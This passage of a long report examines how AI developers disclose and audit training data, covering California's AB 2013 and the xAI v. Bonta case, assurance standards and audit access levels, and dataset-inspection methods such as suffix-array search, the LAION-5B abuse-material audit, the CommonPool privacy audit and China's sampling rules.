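The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The assessors had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check the documents against it. This matters most for the "correctness" dimension, which they define as information being accurate, validated and reliable. Apertus scored 100% for correctness on public datasets, but a developer that invented a plausible list of datasets could presumably have scored the same.

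The method also makes some developers' work easier. Bria AI stated that it trained only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. SmolLM3 and Apertus both scored 100% for transparency about crawled data, but they were graded only on completeness and correctness because the other dimensions didn't apply. Bielik's lowest score, 51.46%, was for the usefulness of its information on crawled data. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so they will have to complete the hardest part of the template. The good grades of a few small and open projects show that the template is workable, but they are weaker evidence that a large commercial developer could complete it as easily, or would want to.

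The survey ended more than six months before enforcement began, so it does not cover what the largest developers have published since. Their California disclosures give some idea of how much detail they volunteer. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure covers the company's systems together and groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also states that it began collecting data around 2018. The publisher surely knew already that OpenAI uses public web text, so it would learn little from this. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

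In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls early compliance "broad and vague" at best and notes that OpenAI's disclosure doesn't tell copyright holders whether the company used their work. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the composition of training data remained among the most opaque areas, especially how developers acquire data and what its characteristics are. That edition came out just before AB 2013 took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the law but can't show its effects.

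### The dispute in xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It posted its own limited disclosure the next day. In January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

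xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains three constitutional arguments. The first concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that this protection extends to trade secrets. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because competitors don't know them. It gives the example of legal text. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, while a few also use less obvious sources and get a better model as a result. Once a developer has to publish its list, everyone else can copy it, and the secret is worth nothing.

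xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, by forcing it to make statements it would rather not make. It wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", under which California would need a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law. It compares AB 2013 to an earlier California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies, which the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, had subjected to strict scrutiny in 2024. Even under a milder test, xAI argues, the law should fail, because consumers care about how well a model performs and can't do much with a list of datasets.

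Its third argument is that AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The statute doesn't define "dataset", and xAI complains that it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Whatever its legal merit, this is a fair complaint about the drafting, because OpenAI's broad categories and a list of 200,000 domains could both count as a high-level summary.

California responds that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state has more freedom to require. It argues that buyers can use them to compare systems and judge where a model may be biased or limited. It also points out that the law only calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data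 and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. That objection has moral force, but it doesn't fully answer the legal argument, since a particular selection of other people's material can be a trade secret.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through the order claim by claim. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had argued only in general terms. The company acknowledged that AI companies' datasets overlap, but did not allege that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. On the claim that the law was vague, the judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

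The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they inform people choosing between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought at least some consumers could probably learn something useful from information about training data, but that the evidence on whether the law went too far was still underdeveloped. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

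xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November. For now, the duty to disclose remains in force, and the appeal is only about temporary relief. The outcome could still affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern among legal experts that a broad ruling on free speech could undermine AI disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York that have nothing to do with training data.

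The publisher has less at stake in the case than it might seem. California defends AB 2013 as a way to help consumers choose products, and says it requires only general descriptions. The more the state relies on that defence, the harder it will be to later demand the names of individual websites, which would mainly benefit copyright holders. This is less of a problem under EU law, because the AI Act expressly lists helping copyright holders as one purpose of the summary. The Commission still made allowance for trade secrets when it decided how much detail to require.

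### Are summaries worth having?

Orr doubts that more detailed summaries would solve the problem. He argues that people can know what is in a dataset and still know little about why it is there or how they could contest it. For example, several large developers run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers prioritise pages. Research suggests that such priorities can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A list of the collected domains would show this imbalance but not which decision caused it. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look orderly, so readers can't see where the developer could have chosen differently.

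He is right about many of the questions people ask about datasets, especially questions about bias. A community whose language barely appears in the training data needs to know whether the developer couldn't find any text, filtered it out by accident or decided it wasn't worth the cost, because each cause calls for a different remedy. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires an actor to justify its conduct, which a list of sources doesn't do.

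A publisher first needs to know whether the developer copied its articles, and a summary can help to answer that even if it doesn't explain the developer's reasons. The publisher can search for its articles in any dataset the summary names, and can use the collection period to decide which months of server logs to examine. A false answer on the form can expose the developer to a fine. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces the free-speech organisation's brief in support of disclosure, argues more broadly that a few large companies control the information about how these systems work, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly.

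All of these benefits depend on detail, and the disclosures that Orr criticises have very little of it. He would prefer developers to give their reasons for choosing datasets, which would be even harder to obtain by law. The implementation diary that Hutchinson and colleagues recommend would record those reasons, but it would also reveal much more about a developer's methods than a list of sources does. If xAI regards the size of its datasets as a trade secret, it would be very unlikely to agree to publish its engineers' reasons for choosing them. Having an outside examiner read such records in confidence is more realistic than making them public.

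## Internal controls and independent assurance of data governance

An outside examiner can read only the records that a developer's staff have kept. Which records they keep depends largely on the developer's internal controls, meaning its own rules and checks for handling data.

### Controls and the evidence they leave

In a well-run company, an engineer who wants to add a licensed news archive to the next training run files a request, and a lawyer reads the licence and approves or refuses the request before anyone downloads a file. The storage system then gives access only to the people named in the approval. Software logs each step as the text moves towards the training run. A retention rule sets the date by which the company must delete the archive, and one named employee is responsible for the archive throughout.

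| Control | Evidence it leaves | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before collection | A dated request, the licence and the lawyer's decision | Staff may have downloaded the data first and asked afterwards |
| Access rights | A list of permitted users and a log of who opened the files | Somebody with access may have made a copy elsewhere |
| Lineage log | The path of each dataset from its source to a training run | Work done by hand may leave no entry |
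| Retention rule | A deletion date and a record of the deletion | Backups may survive, and so may models trained on the data |
| Named responsibility | An owner's name and signature | The owner may have no power to stop a training run |

Lineage is especially hard to check. Pearce (2019), in *Data Auditing*, distinguishes checks on the state of data at one moment from checks on whether it kept its original value as it moved between systems. The most popular check on movement is to count the rows at each end, which Pearce calls rudimentary. The collection that a volunteer mislabelled as "MIT" would pass that check, because all 2,000 of the publisher's articles arrived and only their licence changed. An auditor would also have to compare the licence entries with those in the university's original release, because the developer's own log would start at Hugging Face, where the label was already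 wrong.

The developer also runs the logging software, so an auditor needs to know who can edit the log and what kinds of work bypass it. The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that another team keeps for another reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends tracking computing power for this purpose. Suppose the data centre's records show 1 million processor-hours in March, and the training logs account for 820,000. The developer then has to explain the other 180,000, which might have gone to serving users or to an unlogged training run. The comparison can point to an unlogged run but can't show what data the run used. Brundage and colleagues also warn that this accounting is technically difficult.

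### Auditors inside the company

Many companies employ internal auditors to check whether their colleagues follow the rules. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. Most of its authors worked at Google. One of its examples is a fictional photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm, and confirm which of the company's declared principles apply.
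2. **Mapping.** They list the people who worked on the product, interview them and read the existing records of its development.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the required documents exist, including a datasheet for the training data. The booth's model learned from a public set of celebrity photographs, and its datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in them were 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs that are likely to make the product fail, and rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is. The smile detector works less well for some groups.
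5. **Reflection.** The auditors and engineers agree on a plan, which might include adding photographs of underrepresented people and training a new version.

All the documents go into a design history file, from which a reader should be able to reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues took this idea from the medical device industry. In the publisher's case, such a file could show who decided to use the public web archive and whether anybody asked about reposted articles.

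Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies often withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. But they also share an interest with the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Under their procedure, auditors may write missing documents themselves, in which case they rely partly on their own account. They also judge the company against its own principles, so a developer that never promised to respect licences could pass without respecting them.

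### Criteria from outside the company

Several laws and standards offer criteria that the developer did not write. Some criteria cover processes, such as whether staff record where data came from, and others cover the resulting condition of the data.

**Article 10 of the AI Act** covers both how developers prepare data and the quality of the data that results. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or banks use to assess credit. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Paragraph 2 requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, for dealing with its origin, and for finding biases and gaps. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and accurate as the developer can reasonably make it. The plain-language summary on the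 same page leaves out these qualifications and describes the data as "free of errors", a standard that no large dataset meets.

Under Article 10, data is "complete" if it covers what the purpose requires, even if the developer also used other data. The dataset for a hiring system could cover every relevant occupation while the developer failed to disclose a second dataset. The article also includes no test of whether the developer had permission to use the data. Its aim, according to the passage of the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, is for systems to work as intended, safely and without unlawful discrimination. The article would rarely help the publisher in any case, because a general-purpose language model is not a high-risk system in itself.

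The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission proposed the delay, citing late appointments of the bodies that would assess compliance and a lack of harmonised standards, which turn the law's general terms into specific technical requirements. Auditors can already apply Article 10 voluntarily, but without harmonised standards they have to decide what "sufficiently representative" means.

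The GDPR's accountability duty, in Article 5(2), requires the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data to comply with the law's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The principles mostly concern results, such as keeping the data accurate and not holding it in identifiable form for longer than necessary, but the duty to demonstrate compliance concerns process, since a developer can't meet it without records. This duty partly reverses the usual burden of proof, which helps the person whom the publisher's reporter interviewed, but the publisher can't use it to protect its copyright.

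**ISO/IEC 5259** is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. One part defines quality measures that an auditor can apply to the data, and others cover processes and management. According to BSI, the British standards body, the part on governance is meant to help an organisation's governing body direct and oversee its data-quality work, and the detailed requirements are in other parts.

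ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole management system for AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. Under its data controls, an organisation documents how it acquires and prepares data, sets quality requirements and has a process for recording provenance. An audit against the standard is almost entirely a test of process. The organisation sets many of the requirements itself, and the auditor checks whether it follows them.

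**The GAO framework** comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the most practical of the five because it tells auditors what to collect. To test the developer's process, auditors check the data's sources by reading provenance records and interviewing the people who manage the data. To test the result, they sample the training data and run their own statistics to verify the developer's assessment of its reliability. They also ask how the developer separated training data from test data. This matters to the publisher, whose articles the developer might have held back for testing.

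None of the five contains a test for whether a developer complied with a copyright licence, so an auditor checking this has to take the criteria from the licences.

### An assurance engagement on one claim

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner collects evidence about someone else's claim and gives a written conclusion that others can rely on. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the international auditing standards board IAASB, governs such work on subjects other than past financial results. It could apply to a developer's claim that "all licensed data was used within its licence".

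Suppose the developer holds 60 data licences. One of them, from a newspaper group, allows it to train text models on the group's articles until 30 June 2026 and forbids it to share the articles with contractors.

The auditor and the developer first need to agree on what the claim means. "Used" might include testing a model on the articles or generating synthetic text from them. The licence might leave unclear whether the developer can keep selling a model after June if it trained the model in May. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria for judging the claim must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so the auditor can't simply accept the reading that suits the developer. The criteria must also be available to the report's users. Data licences are often confidential, so the developer may have to publish a summary of the terms the auditor tested.

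The developer is the responsible party because it answers for how it used the data. It usually checks its own compliance and signs a statement, which the auditor then tests. A useful statement would list all 60 licences, the datasets they cover and every training run that used those datasets. The auditor also has to decide how large an error must be to matter to the report's users. One misplaced article is a tiny share of a training dataset, but sharing one confidential archive with a contractor could matter a great deal to the newspaper group.

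The auditor can trace the evidence in two directions. The first is to start from the newspaper group's licence, follow the lineage log to each training run, check the dates and look for contractors in the access log. This can reveal misuse of data that the developer has listed. The second is to start from a training run, pick datasets that went into it and look for the licence behind each one. This can reveal licensed data that the developer left off its list.

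The standard requires the auditor to ask staff whether they know of any suspected or alleged misstatement. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must do enough further work to resolve the matter. For example, the approved list might contain no contractors, but the access log shows that a contractor opened the archive on 3 May. The auditor would also have to consider whether the approved lists for the other licences are reliable. If the auditor brings in a copyright lawyer to interpret the terms, the auditor must assess that lawyer's competence and objectivity.

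An auditor cannot follow every file through every run, so they test a sample. For example, they might examine all the licences with unusual restrictions and a random selection of the rest. The next section covers how many items a sample needs.

If the evidence supports the claim, the auditor issues an unmodified conclusion. The auditor issues a qualified conclusion to accept the claim except for a specified problem, such as the contractor's access, and an adverse conclusion to reject it. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can disclaim a conclusion. The developer can't get an unmodified conclusion by restricting what the auditor sees. If the proposed terms are so restrictive that the auditor expects to disclaim a conclusion, ISAE 3000 generally forbids taking the job as an assurance engagement.

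The standard has two levels of assurance:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Work on controls | Consider how the developer prepared its statement | Evaluate the relevant controls and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
| Further tests | Look where errors are likely, and dig deeper if something seems wrong | Also test whether controls work, if the auditor relies on them or can't get enough evidence otherwise |
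| Typical conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong | "In our opinion", the claim is correct in all material respects |

An auditor can rarely get enough evidence to assess a claim about a dataset of billions of words without relying on the developer's internal controls. A reasonable-assurance engagement would therefore have to test whether the developer's approvals and access limits work. A limited-assurance report could rest mainly on questions to staff and comparisons between documents, which makes it much weaker, though a careless reader may not notice the difference.

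The publisher would gain little from either report. It never gave the developer a licence, so the developer could have trained on all 10,000 articles and still be telling the truth about its licensed data. The 2,000 articles in the volunteer's collection are a harder case because they came with a licence, and an auditor who accepts the "MIT" label would find no violation.

### What a certificate covers

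A developer can also seek certification of its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier assesses the system as a whole and does not give an opinion on particular claims about data.

ISO/IEC 42006, from ISO (2025), is a standard for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, access to the client's documentation and, in a compulsory annex, how much time an audit should take. Certifiers must keep checking clients after the first audit, and can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard sets specific competence criteria because the market is new. Auditors with years of experience in factory quality systems may be unfamiliar with machine learning records such as training logs.

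Anyone relying on such a certificate should read its scope first, because a company could certify the part of its business that sells a chatbot and leave out the team that collects training data.

### How much outside auditors need to see

An outside auditor who can only query the finished model can't check any of the controls described above. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to the access the auditor had. Each level includes the access given at the previous levels.

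| Level | Access to training data and logs | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about its training | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs, subsets of the data and records of computing use | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
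| 3, high | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, plus unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The publisher's case needs at least level 3. At level 2, an auditor could search part of the dataset for the articles, but would have to assume that the rest was similar and that the developer had disclosed every run, so the completeness claim would remain untested. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027, and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are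 very uncertain.

Their levels are for audits of safety and security. The risks they list include misuse, unreliable behaviour and data theft, but not copyright infringement, so an auditor might have full access to the training data and never be asked to look for the publisher's articles.

Developers object that giving auditors such access would expose trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, particularly if one audit firm works for several competitors, but businesses already handle it in mergers. A "clean team" examines confidential files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, on devices that the developer monitors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards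 already allow.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws on AI auditing that three US states passed in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. In California, SB 813 starts work on standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state could license auditors.

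These laws are mainly about safety. The Illinois audit supports a duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so an auditor could complete it without examining any data licences. Still, the laws could help future dataset audits by creating a profession of auditors with recognised standards, and Illinois has set a precedent for giving auditors access by law instead of at the developer's invitation.

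### Good procedures, bad data

A common objection to certificates is that a company can follow all its procedures and still train on bad data. With the volunteer's collection, for example, the developer's lawyer could have read the "MIT" label and approved the request, the log could have been complete, and the named owner could have signed. An auditor checking the procedure would have found everything in order, although the developer had no right to use the publisher's 2,000 articles commercially.

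One reply is that auditors can also test results by tracing a sample of datasets back to the original rights holders, much as GAO's auditors check samples of training data instead of accepting the developer's own assessment. Another is that inspecting data can't reveal a dataset the developer withheld, but evidence about procedures, such as access logs and computing records, might.

Both replies support doing the two kinds of test together, but neither justifies a developer in presenting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its data is lawful. The certificate is better evidence that, if the publisher complained, somebody at the company would be responsible for dealing with the complaint and would have records to consult.

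### Who pays the auditor

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients encouraged auditors to approve what they should have questioned. They consider a fee that doesn't depend on the result essential but not sufficient, because the auditor may still hope for more work or for access to the next model.

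Defenders of the arrangement argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI audits, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Its collapse shows that the penalty for a bad audit can be severe, but the risk of that penalty didn't stop the firm from approving the books.

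Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms disclose their financial ties, keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. They also propose that staff wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit. These rules are hard to apply in a small field. By their estimate, specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.

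Alternatively, someone other than the audited developer could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but they don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers look promising for copyright, since a company that insures a developer against infringement claims could lose money if the auditor misses unlicensed data. But the insurer might keep the findings to itself and raise the premium.

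A data owner that is selling a licence can also write a right of audit into the contract, including the right to choose the auditor. The newspaper group could do this, but the publisher has no contract with the developer, so it would have to persuade a court or a regulator to order an inspection.

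## Inspecting what a dataset contains

Even an auditor with full access to the training data can't read all of it. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 33,000 years to read a trillion words. Auditors search the dataset for particular text, compare its files with lists of known files, run classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) or read a small random sample. These methods are prone to different errors, so the choice depends on which claim the auditor wants to check.

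### Searching for exact text

Scanning the whole dataset for every query would be very slow, so auditors first build an index. The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To find the first one, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With 5 trillion entries, this takes about 43 steps, and finding the last occurrence takes about another 43. The program then calculates the number of occurrences from these two positions in the list.

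*Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes of four open datasets, including C4, that together cover 5 trillion tokens. At 7 bytes per token, the indexes take up about 35 terabytes. On a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, the Infini-gram search engine counted a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase, so an auditor can see where a match came from.

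The toolkit in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) combines search with statistics on the whole dataset. Listing the web domains in C4 took less than six minutes and cost about $0.90 in computing. Counting domains by the amount of text took three and a half hours and cost about $33. An auditor with access to the data could therefore check the list of top domains in an EU public summary cheaply. Search takes longer to set up because indexing a large dataset can take a few days.

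Both tools look for exact matches. If a website reposted one of the publisher's articles with a few words changed, a search for the full article would find nothing. Searching for shorter passages helps, but these may also match other sources, since a sentence from a press release may appear in dozens of newspapers. The auditor needs passages long enough to be distinctive but short enough to survive editing.

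*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a language model's answers back to the training data by automatically finding passages that appear in both. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the tool splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data. It then adjusts the runs so that they don't break words, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. In one example, a short biography of Celine Dion produces matches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Such a match shows that the words are in the training data, but not which document the model learned them from.

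An auditor could run the publisher's articles, instead of a model's answer, through the same procedure. A lightly edited copy would show up as several long matches, with gaps where the wording differs.

Frequent small changes defeat this approach. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming identifiers, such as variables. OLMoTrace had an advantage over a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each new name broke a match, and the remaining fragments also appeared in many other files. A thoroughly paraphrased or translated article would probably escape detection in the same way.

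### Matching files against a list: LAION-5B

An auditor can search for particular images using a list of their fingerprints instead of the images themselves, but this can't find images that aren't on the list. A cryptographic hash, like the checksums in Croissant records, identifies an exact file and misses any copy that somebody has resized or saved again. A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like, so it can still match a copy after such changes, but it occasionally matches the wrong picture.

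LAION-5B is a dataset of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material.

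Checking every link would have been a huge job, so Thiel first narrowed the search using LAION's own classifier for unsafe images, according to 404 Media. Microsoft's PhotoDNA then compared perceptual hashes of the selected images with databases of known abuse material. The researchers never viewed the images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains.

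Thiel also looked for images that resembled the confirmed ones. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the numbers for one segment of the dataset, where PhotoDNA found 27 matches. A search for the images most similar to these (their nearest neighbours) produced 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. Nobody could check the 819 candidates that were no longer online, although a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier might still have had copies.

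Thiel examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media put the number of suspected instances at 3,226. The researchers called the validated figure "a significant undercount". It is low because the 32 million entries were less than 1% of the dataset, many links were dead, and PhotoDNA recognises only known images. An auditor can't scale the figure up to the full dataset, because Thiel chose the entries most likely to be harmful.

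LAION took its datasets offline while it investigated. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, which omits the links to the detected material but may still link to abuse images that were not detected. The re-release did not change the copies that people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

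### Classifiers and people: CommonPool

No list exists of all the personal information on the web, so an auditor has to rely on software that recognises what personal information looks like. Most items in a large dataset are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For example, if a dataset of 1 billion documents includes 1,000 harmful ones, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Somebody would have to read all the flagged documents to find the 900, and would still miss the 100 that the classifier didn't flag.

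In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used software, human checks and random sampling to audit DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions that had been downloaded about 2 million times. Its datasheet warned that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present, and the audit estimated how much there was.

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read any text inside the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio, which detects names, addresses, identity numbers and similar details. Presidio flagged about 4,100 captions as containing government identity numbers, but some were random strings of digits, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them. They found real credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

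Their count of résumés shows how much of the work people still had to do:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text in the image matched words such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,770 |
| The image could still be downloaded | 3,634 |
| A person confirmed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake | 805 |
| A public profile or news item shared at least three details with it | 168 |

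More than three quarters of the downloaded images were false alarms at the first human check. The sample was a random thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 confirmed documents imply about 168,000 in the full dataset. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues estimated between 136,000 and 200,000.

That range covers only sampling error. Human checks removed the false alarms but couldn't recover résumés the software had missed, such as those in other languages or those whose owners had no public profile. Hong and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

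Hong and colleagues also tested a privacy measure in CommonPool, whose download program by default blurs faces found by a detection algorithm. The algorithm found about 91% of faces in the creators' own evaluation, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed at least 100 million across the dataset. Saying that the faces were blurred therefore describes the procedure accurately, but could badly mislead anyone who takes it to mean that no recognisable faces remain.

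### China's sampling rules

China has gone further than the EU or California in setting a numerical pass mark for training data. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) came from the country's cybersecurity standards committee and supports the process by which companies register public AI services with the authorities. It calls for two checks:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must pass.
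- Software checks at least 10% of the data, using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% must pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. Developers must also sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Illegal and "unhealthy" content together cover 29 of the 31 risks.

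The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration followed this with two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. Both keep the 4,000-item sample and the pass marks of 96% and 98%. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025) applies them separately to each type of data, such as text or images, but puts them in an appendix of reference methods. *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) puts them in its main text.

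Some of the other checks are stricter. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items and looks for personal information, and every item that contains any must have the person's consent or another legal basis. GB/T 45652 also has the assessor draw at least 1,000 items and check that the developer has identified and dealt with the main risks of copyright infringement. This depends heavily on the developer's records, because a reader can't tell from an article's text whether anyone licensed it. (The licence audits described earlier had to trace datasets back to their authors for the same reason.)

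A developer can carry out the 2024 assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does the work itself, at least three senior people must sign the report, which gives the authorities someone to hold responsible. It is less clear whether the authorities check the results closely. A note on the English translation of GB/T 45654 expresses doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

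### What 4,000 items can show

If 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items pass, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{4000}} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true pass rate is therefore probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 4,000 items say as much about a billion documents as about a million. This makes sampling remarkably cheap for estimating proportions.

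Even with the margin, a dataset that should fail the test can pass by chance. If 4.5% of its items are bad, about 7% of samples would still pass, and a developer that drew ten fresh samples would have a roughly even chance of at least one pass. An auditor who reads a report of a passing sample should find out who drew it and how many others they drew.

A 96% pass rate also permits up to 40 million harmful items in a dataset of a billion. The standard treats all failures alike, so one article that infringes copyright counts the same as one that promotes terrorism.

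A random sample with no harmful items can't show that the whole dataset is free of them. If a fraction $p$ of the items are harmful, the chance that 4,000 random items include none of them is $(1-p)^{4000}$. This chance is 5% when $p \approx 3/4000$, or 0.075%. A dataset of a billion items could therefore contain 750,000 harmful ones even if reviewers found none in the sample, and more if they overlooked some.

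For rarer material, the sample is almost useless. If one item in a million is harmful, the chance of meeting at least one is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{4000} \approx 0.4\%$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of something that occurs once in a million items, people would need to read about 3 million randomly chosen items. At a minute each, that would take one person 25 years of full-time work. Thiel's 1,008 validated images are about one in 5 million LAION-5B entries, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including one of them.

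The publisher has a similar problem. If all 10,000 of its articles were in a dataset of a billion documents, a sample of 4,000 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Even if an article did appear in the sample, the person reading it might not recognise it, since a reposted copy may not name the publisher.

### Which claims need exhaustive matching

Claims about proportions suit sampling, and claims that something is absent generally need a search of the whole dataset.

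| Content claim | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of this source is harmful | People read a random sample | Readers may overlook harmful items or disagree about them |
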